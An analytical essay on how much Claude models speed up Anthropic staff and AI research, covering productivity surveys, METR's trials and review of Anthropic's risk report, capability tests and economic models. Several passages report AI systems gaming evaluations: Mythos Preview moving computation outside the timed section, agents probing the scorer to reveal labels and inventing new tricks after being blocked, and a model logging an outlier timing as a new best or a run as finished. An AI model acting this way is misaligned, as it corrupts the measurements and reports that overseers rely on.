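Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts the fourfold gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he points out that "productivity uplift" can mean several things. It could mean how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It could also be a much stronger claim about how much faster everyone would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to do equally well without AI.

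Estimates of the speedup can differ widely depending on whether they measure time saved or value produced. In a hypothetical week, a researcher spends 30 hours with Claude on planned experiments that would have taken her 45 hours by hand. She spends another 10 hours having Claude build dashboards and small tools that would have taken her 115 hours. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 160 hours, so she can truthfully report a gain of 4x. But she would never have spent 115 hours on those tools. If they are worth 5 hours of her time, she has produced 50 hours' worth of value in a 40-hour week, a gain of 1.25x.

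Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the stronger kind of gain is about 1.55x across all activities and 1.75x for research engineering. He wrote when Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. He also believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would put the gain closer to 1.5x than to 4x. That is an outsider's impression, and he proposes testing it with a survey of staff who understand the different definitions, preferably run by a third party.

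METR (2026) tried to avoid the problem by asking people how much more value they created with AI, instead of how much faster they worked. It surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. Kwa puts their average answer at around 2x, half of what Anthropic's research staff estimated at about the same time. Anthropic's staff may have gained more, since they had a better model and long practice with it, but the difference in the question could also explain the gap. The two surveys aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

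### Sixteen people and a question about risk

Anthropic has also surveyed staff to assess the risk that a model could automate AI R&D. It makes this assessment under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safeguards and reporting to what its models can do. By early 2026, most of its tests for this had become too easy for its models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and in its February 2026 Risk Report it concluded that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

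In the system card for that model, Anthropic reported that staff estimated their productivity gains at between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%. The mean is based on only 16 answers, and leaving out one answer of 700% would lower it to about 115%.

The answers that mattered for the risk were staff's judgments of whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Someone could reasonably answer "no" and still report a large productivity gain, because a tool can double a researcher's output without being able to do the job alone.

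METR examined the survey in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought replacement almost impossible had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR considered this a significant flaw in evidence that the risk was very low. It recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

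METR also thought the survey's framing could have influenced the answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's policy that requires stricter safeguards, and the introduction told staff that their answers would be a main input to the decision on that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated these problems, and the small number of respondents, as minor.

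Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic intended it. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had miscounted this missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people thought replacement unlikely, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

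METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But it warned that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. The likely bias here is towards understating what Claude can do, while in the productivity surveys it is towards overstating it. An employee's answer could therefore depend on what she thinks the company will use it for.

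METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the original Risk Report alone, but it relied mostly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, which if anything makes the published criticism more credible. Anthropic requested no redactions.

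### When METR timed programmers

METR's scepticism about such surveys comes largely from an experiment it ran between February and June 2025. Experienced programmers listed tasks they intended to do on open-source projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI, and the programmer recorded how long the task took. This random assignment meant that the tasks where AI was allowed should have been as difficult, on average, as those where it wasn't.

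METR (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and they thought it had taken about 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

If Anthropic's staff had made the same error in August 2025, their 50% gain would disappear, and the fourfold gain of March 2026 would shrink to about 2.7x. The error may not carry over, because Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience with AI tools, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with them. The trial also tested models from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is out of date. Programmers may still misjudge how much time they save, because they can't observe how long a task they handed to an agent would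 have taken them on their own.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first experiment now needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

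METR considers these results unreliable, and probably too low, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

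When developers hold back a few tasks from a study, the result can miss most of the time AI saves them. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each, on which AI saves 5%, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours each with AI. AI cuts her total from 80 hours to 42, but if she submits only the first eight tasks, METR measures a saving of 5%. The example overstates the missed benefit if she would never have done the two long tasks by hand, but 5% is still a poor guide to AI's effect on her work.

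Some programmers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how much time a task had taken. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent analysis of the same data posted on a forum in March 2026, puts the speed-up at 5% to 25% depending on the context, and at 6% for the sample as a whole. Assumptions that favour large speed-ups raise the overall estimate to 20%, which the author does not offer as a best guess. Even 20% could be far too low for the heaviest users of AI, because reanalysis can't recover the tasks that nobody submitted.

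### Do staff choose the right tasks?

In its 2025 study, Anthropic responded to METR's first trial. METR had found that AI did worst in large, complicated codebases that the programmer knew well, where much of the necessary knowledge was not written down. Anthropic's staff said in interviews that they kept tasks like these for themselves. They may therefore have learned to use Claude only where it helps, a skill that Anthropic argued METR's study had not accounted for.

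The argument is reasonable, and METR's second experiment supports part of it. Programmers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so they at least had firm views on where it was useful. But METR's first trial allowed AI on half the tasks without requiring it, so those programmers could also have worked by hand whenever they thought AI would slow them down. It slowed them down anyway, because they misjudged when it was helping.

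Anthropic's survey shows signs of the same trouble. Some respondents spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to clean up its mistakes. Good delegation would also have to produce a large speedup to explain the reported average. If staff gained nothing in the 41% of their work that they did without Claude, a gain of 50% overall means that the other 59% went about 85% faster. METR's returning programmers, starting in the same month, completed their tasks about 22% faster. Their true speedup was probably larger because of the tasks they held back, but 22% is far below 85%.

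Even perfect choices about what to delegate would show only that Claude helped, not that staff can tell whether it made them 20% or 50% faster, and the trial cast doubt on that ability. The argument from delegation has also weakened over time, because Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges and staff can hardly be reserving all the difficult parts for themselves.

An experiment inside Anthropic could test the claim better. METR has suggested running short, intensive trials with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Either could work with volunteers from Anthropic's staff, though fixed tasks wouldn't measure how well people choose what to delegate.

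### A direction and a rough range

The evidence that Anthropic's staff have become faster since late 2025 is fairly strong. Merged lines of code per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Longer code probably explains only a small part of this increase, because AI already wrote most of the code at the start of the period and Kwa hears that the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones. METR has also had difficulty finding programmers willing to work without AI, which suggests that the tools had become more useful, although people may prefer them partly because they make work more pleasant.

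The evidence for August 2025 is consistent with a productivity gain anywhere from almost zero to the reported 50%, though the rise in pull requests makes some gain likely.

A speedup of about 1.5x to 3x seems reasonable for Anthropic's technical staff in the spring of 2026. Greenblatt's guess and Rush's discounted figures are near the bottom of that range. Kwa's estimate of 2.5x is in the upper half, and he calculates that the gain would be about 3.2x if AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast and each line of code were worth as much as before. The poll's median of 4x is above the range, but Anthropic itself expected the true figure to be lower. These estimates share some evidence and rely heavily on judgement, so their rough agreement is only weak support for the range. Individual staff may well gain more than 3x, especially those who mostly write code that is easy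 to check.

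## How well does Claude do research tasks?

Claude does well at research tasks when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score each attempt. It does much worse when it has to decide which question to pursue or whether to believe a result. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests and an independent study led by Princeton researchers. These measure what the models can do, not how much staff produce or how fast AI improves.

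### Making training code run faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and the final version must still pass the original correctness checks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 specifies that the code runs on an ordinary processor, without the specialised chips that frontier models need.

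In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives average speedups of 16.5x for Opus 4.5, 34x for Opus 4.6 and 52x for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

The size of these multiples depends on how wasteful the original code was. If a program spends 98 of its 100 minutes on needless work, removing that work makes it 50 times as fast. Engineers have presumably removed most such waste from the code for a frontier training run, because every hour of chip time is expensive, so the same skill might save only a few per cent there. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. It considers comparisons between models, and between a model and a person on the same task, more informative than the multiple.

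Even the comparison with a person is easy to overstate. Successive speed-ups multiply, so two fourfold improvements make the code 16 times as fast and three make it 64 times as fast. Mythos Preview's score of 52x is therefore equivalent to slightly less than three fourfold improvements, and is not thirteen times as good as a score of 4x. Later improvements are probably harder to find, but a person with several weeks might find some of them too.

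Mythos Preview also found a way to cheat by moving the calculation out of the timed part of the program, so that the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded the trials its checks flagged, and people verified the top-scoring ones.

The test is one of a set of AI R&D tests that had mostly become too easy for Anthropic's models by early 2026. Mythos Preview beat nearly all the thresholds. On the task of writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) for an unfamiliar language, however, it passed 77% of the complex tests, short of the 90% that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work. Such scores don't show that a model could greatly speed up AI R&D, because research also takes skills that the set doesn't test.

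### Sessions that needed no correction

Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds in its staff's real work. A Claude model reads a Claude Code session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, according to the Anthropic essay.

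In one such task, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude went through the running jobs and changed one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging option. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days.

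Anthropic chose this example, so it probably shows Claude doing better than average. The result was also easier to check than much research is. The engineer didn't know the cause in advance, but anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

The success rate is less reliable when mistakes are hard to see, because it depends partly on users noticing them. The Mythos Preview system card describes a session in which a user asked for a tutorial on adapting chip optimisations to another type of chip. The user found four factual errors, some of them after asking for fact-checking. The model also invented a programming function, and it reported a training run as finished because it had mistaken the target for the current progress. A less careful user might have corrected nothing, and the judge might then have counted the session as a success.

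Staff may also have learned which open-ended tasks to give Claude and how to describe them, which would raise the success rate without any change in the model. But the rise from one in four to three in four within six months is so large that Claude very probably improved.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers spend much of their day deciding what to try next. To test Claude on these decisions, Anthropic searched Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. The researchers were working on open-ended questions, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. Anthropic showed various Claude models each session up to the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude judge, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done.

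Anthropic reports that across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64%. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these results don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. An average chess player could often improve on a grandmaster's moves if tested only on positions where the grandmaster had blundered.

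To check whether the judge simply favours Claude, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which is good evidence against such a bias.

The second test also helps interpret the first. Suppose every decision belongs to one of the two groups, and Mythos Preview's suggestions are better 64% of the time in the first group and 20% of the time in the second. (Anthropic gives the 20% for its models in general.) If a quarter of researchers' decisions are detours, the model's suggestion is better 31% of the time overall. For it to be better half the time, about 68% of their decisions would have to be detours, which seems unlikely.

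This calculation is somewhat unfair to Claude. When the researcher's move is already strong, a model can match it without beating it, so Claude wasn't necessarily worse in the other 80% of cases. The judge also had to guess where Claude's suggestions would have led, since nobody had tried them.

A model like this could still give useful second opinions to a researcher who is stuck. To run an investigation alone, it would also have to identify when to reconsider. The test didn't measure that, because Anthropic had already picked the moments for reconsidering.

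### Nine agents and an open problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents carried out a whole investigation into an AI safety problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers imitate this situation with two models. A weak model, the teacher, labels a set of examples and gets some wrong. A stronger model, the student, then trains on those labels. The aim is to make the student perform as well as if all the labels had been correct.

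Researchers score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student achieves when trained on correct labels. In an invented example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 23% of the 20-point gap, and one that brings it to 79.4% recovers 97%.

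*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compared Claude with human researchers on a project using two small, openly available models, which had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the paper's authors spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the models. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

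The agents came up with ideas, tested them and shared their findings on a forum. People chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers.

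The comparison with the researchers favours the agents. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. At eight hours a day, the researchers would have worked 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and see their score each time. Wen and colleagues concede that the agents were in effect developing their methods on the final test. The 97% is therefore probably somewhat too high.

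Some agents exploited the scoring system by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up or down, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random starting values for the training and kept whichever happened to score best. On a separate task, where the models had to judge whether code was correct, an agent ran the code instead. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tasks.

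The researchers tested the agents' two best methods on mathematics and coding problems to see whether they worked beyond the original test. The best method did, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about double the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but reduced performance in coding.

The method was less successful in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. It uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate how far to trust each of the teacher's labels, then corrects the doubtful ones. Wen and colleagues think Sonnet 4's preferences, as they measured them, were too weak to use for correcting the labels.

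In its summary, Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective one. According to the original write-up, that method had recovered only 78% of the gap in the small models, while another had recovered 93%. The trial therefore does not show whether the agents' best method would work at production scale. Agents have since had more success with a large model, when Anthropic used them to repair alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

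Wen and colleagues suggest that many cheap attempts could make up for a lack of *research taste*, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. That is plausible when a scoring system can quickly separate good ideas from bad ones. Anthropic picked this problem partly because it has such a system, and acknowledges that most AI safety problems don't.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without using an automatic score. They gave the agents the main research question from each of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. Each paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

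One question was whether a model's personality can be split into separate traits that people could adjust by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when changes in the data made the predictions less accurate, but not when the changes were harmless.

The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with different companies' models. Each had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for chips. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented chip servers kept crashing, an agent traced the crashes to a missing folder. People stepped in only to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents did better than most of the researchers' colleagues had expected. Nine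 of eleven had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The graders still rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 (reject) and the alarm paper a 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents tested them on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and gave up on ideas too soon. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper claiming that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. The grader called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

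The setup included an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft. It found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better design. Claude could therefore criticise its own work correctly without making good use of the criticism. Since both papers were poor, it's unclear whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

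Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them. The agents in the weak-to-strong project behaved worse, perhaps because they had a precise number to raise and unlimited attempts.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A fault in OpenClaw interrupted one run 14 times and the other 5 times, and the agent lost part of its context each time. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. By their own disclosure, several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and this doubt could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs.

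To check whether the harness was to blame, the team repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol used more realistic data, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI R&D.

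Leading conferences have demanding standards, and an agent that falls short of them can still help a researcher who picks the experiments. The study is evidence against the stronger claim that researchers can give an agent a whole open-ended project and get back a result that advances their work.

### Choosing problems and trusting results

Outside testers saw similar weaknesses in Mythos Preview. They gave an early version an unpublished machine learning task, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, according to Anthropic's system card. Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and test the same insights. But the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. It was held back by having little time, though it was helped by a task that was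 unusually easy to check.

Anthropic's staff have seen Claude misjudge its results too. After one job to speed up a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It noted a stable typical time of 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. A researcher who saw only that record would wrongly think the program had become faster.

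People can also be too quick to credit the model. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic made several claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

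Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspects that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents. Respondents reported weaknesses such as research taste, checking results and managing ambiguous week-long tasks.

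Anthropic's essay lists choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends among the things people still do better. The company argues that this may hold back progress less than expected, because most advances in AI come incrementally, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

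If Anthropic is right, Claude can already do much of the work that improves models. But incremental work also requires choosing what to measure and checking that a higher score means a better model. Claude's failures in these tests suggest that people still have to do most of that, even for tasks Anthropic rates as AI-led.

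## Why does faster coding speed up AI progress by less?

Staff say they produce four times as much with AI, but Anthropic estimates that a productivity gain of that size speeds up AI progress less than twofold. Progress speeds up by less because Claude helps with only some of a researcher's work, experiments also need chips, somebody has to check the results, and part of the extra output is worth little. Estimates of the combined effect differ a lot, mainly because nobody is sure how far faster staff can make up for a fixed supply of chips.

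### When only part of the job gets faster

Suppose a research task takes 40 hours, half of it coding and half everything else. If coding becomes four times as fast, it takes 5 hours instead of 20, and the whole task takes 25. The researcher is 1.6 times as fast, not 4 times. Even if the code appeared instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so she could never do more than double her speed. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

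S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the work AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that work becomes, and S is the overall speed-up.

| Share of the work sped up (p) | Overall speed-up if s = 4 | If s = 10 | If the work takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0.6 | 1.8x | 2.2x | 2.5x |
| 0.9 | 3.1x | 5.3x | 10x |

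Some of Anthropic's staff may have been thinking mostly of coding when they estimated a fourfold gain. If coding had filled half their time, a fourfold gain in coding alone would give them an overall gain of 1.6x.

The law also implies that each further gain in coding speed matters less. Once the coding takes 5 hours out of 25, the other work fills 80% of the researcher's time. Making that other work 1.3 times as fast would bring her overall speed-up to 1.96x, almost as much as instant coding would. Better help with planning experiments or interpreting results could therefore speed her up more than even faster coding.

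Amdahl's law somewhat underestimates the speedup because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When code is faster to write, a researcher can try ten variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. The Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa applied to Anthropic's code accounts for some of this shift. If coding is half the job and becomes four times as fast, the formula gives an overall speedup of 2x, compared with 1.6x under Amdahl's law.

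### Faster people, the same chips

Even a researcher who did everything four times as fast would still have to wait for experiments. Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so the company has to test promising ones at scale, and that takes compute. A simple way to include both inputs is:

research progress = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

Labour is the research work staff get done, including what AI adds. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to compute. Doubling both inputs doubles progress. If labour rises fourfold and compute stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 4^a, which is 2 for a = 0.5 and about 1.5 for a = 0.3.

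Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that a is about 0.55 and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. He also attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to better research, and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. On his central guess, a fourfold gain in labour makes research about 2.1 times as fast and AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times as fast.

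The table applies his two-thirds split to other values of a.

| Value of a | Research progress with 4x labour | AI progress with 4x labour | Gain in labour needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 1.7x | 6.3x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

Kwa uses the same central exponent, so his 2.8x gain for researchers becomes 1.77x for AI R&D. He calculates that a gain of about 3.5x would double the pace. That is lower than Greenblatt's 5.3x because Kwa leaves out progress from larger training runs.

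Labour in this formula means the speed of the existing staff. Greenblatt thinks hiring four times as many people would help much less than making everyone four times as fast. Running agents in parallel is probably more like hiring extra staff, since someone has to coordinate the agents and combine their findings.

The formula also assumes labour can partly replace compute. A researcher with more time can design a smaller experiment that answers the same question, or make the code run faster on the same chips. If there are few such opportunities, the gain is smaller. For example, if labour and compute matter equally at the start and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning they replace each other poorly, fourfold labour gives a 1.6x speedup. No amount of labour can then give more than 2x, as in Amdahl's law with p = 0.5. If labour can't replace compute at all, faster researchers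 wait longer for chips. Greenblatt thinks the simpler formula is close enough for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

In practice, compute grows too. Kwa puts its growth at threefold a year, which at Greenblatt's exponent would alone raise total research effort by about 1.6x a year. In one of Kwa's scenarios, compute grows eightfold in two years while researchers' productivity gain reaches 3.5x. Research effort would then be about five times as high, but AI assistance would account for only a factor of two.

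All the values of a are informed guesses. Anthropic's financial accounts could narrow them down, because under this formula a company that divided its research budget efficiently would spend a fraction a of it on staff and the rest on compute. Anthropic has not published that split, and it would be an imperfect guide because a company that can't buy enough chips spends less on them than it would like.

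### Anthropic's own conversion

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated how much its staff's productivity gains speed up AI progress. It combined the roughly fourfold gain that staff had reported with its estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and calculated an acceleration of less than 2x. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity alone would require a gain roughly ten times as large.

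A gain ten times as large as the observed fourfold gain would be about 40x. If progress responds equally strongly over the whole range, *a* would have to be about 0.19, and the fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Separating out larger training runs, as Greenblatt does, raises the implied *a* to 0.25, which is still below his plausible range.

Greenblatt is very sceptical of the 40x figure. He expects AI progress to double at a productivity gain of around 5x, if that means staff do everything five times faster, and he believes the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8x. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. Greenblatt concedes that Anthropic would have a fair point if it only meant that the gain reported in its rather impressionistic survey would have to reach 40x. It may also be partly about diminishing returns, as research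 advances get harder to find. Greenblatt's calculation leaves them out, while Anthropic cites them as a reason why doubling productivity falls far short of doubling progress.

One way a model can cross the automated R&D threshold in Anthropic's RSP is if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Staff who report a 4x gain are close to that threshold if doubling the pace takes a true gain of 5x, but far from it if doubling takes 40x. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its model of this relationship or let a third party review it, and in July 2026 Kwa still could not assess the method because it wasn't public. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human engineers at automated AI R&D, but that judgment covers what the model can do alone, not how much it speeds up staff.

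### Where the work piles up

In its June essay, Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to itself and names human code review as a new bottleneck. An engineer who spent 4 hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need 32 hours a week to read eight times as many lines with the same care. Otherwise, she has to read faster, read less, or leave some of the reading to Claude.

Claude already reads every proposed change, and in Anthropic's test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so adding Claude's review improves on human review alone. But the test doesn't show how well Claude would work as a replacement, because it might miss other mistakes that people did catch. Anthropic also doesn't say how often Claude raises false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

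A study of another company shows in more detail what happens when developers produce code faster than reviewers can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff had unlimited use of AI coding tools, and Claude Code soon became the main one.

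By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The pull requests did not shrink, so developers had not raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Some of the rise had nothing to do with each developer's own use of AI. To isolate the effect of that use, the researchers compared each person's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46x. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, and one alternative method puts the average gain after adoption at only 14%. All of these figures measure output per engineer.

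The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly: the share of pull requests on which they left written comments fell from about 39% to 21%. Changes the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

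The company thus kept up mostly by having people check less. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses faults that take longer to appear and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. Any company can relieve a review bottleneck by checking less, and the resulting problems may not show up for months.

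The evidence from AI developers' public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use, but the difference disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active users of AI may account for it. The number of human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of pull request. AI-written code that left no trace is counted as human, and companies may review their private code differently.

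Besides the backlog in review, Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company has the capacity to pursue. Claude can prepare many of the experiments, but someone still has to decide which ones get chips. The agents also run on chips. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Anthropic runs Claude on its own supply of compute, so heavier use of agents leaves less of it for experiments and customers.

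### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the effect of AI from written code to finished software. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, matched with records of their AI use. The paper found that the number of recorded code changes rose by 40% with tools that complete lines as the developer types. The total increase was 140% when developers also used interactive agents, and 180% when they used autonomous agents as well.

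Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan's account of the paper, developers who used AI had only 50% more projects and 30% more releases than those who didn't. The researchers also found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human steps between code and release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that AI can't easily replace human effort. At that elasticity, if the two contributed equally at the start, unlimited AI effort could raise output by only 26%.

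This is hard to reconcile with the growth in Anthropic's code output. Kwa calculates that if the elasticity between coding and other work were 0.3, an eightfold increase in code would mean that each hour of coding had become about 114 times as productive and that researchers spent only 3.5% of their time on it. He finds that implausible and concludes that the elasticity at Anthropic is at least about 0.5. But if many of the new lines are padding or barely useful, the real increase is smaller and the elasticity could be lower. The two elasticities also measure slightly different things, because AI does some work besides coding and people still do some of the coding.

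Anthropic may well lose less of the gain from faster coding than GitHub developers do. Total usage of apps depends on how much time people have for them, whereas an experiment can be useful to researchers without attracting customers. Anthropic also had better models earlier than most of these developers. But its progress also depends on people who review code, choose experiments and judge results, and no outside study has measured how much of the gain is lost at those steps.

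### What is the extra work worth?

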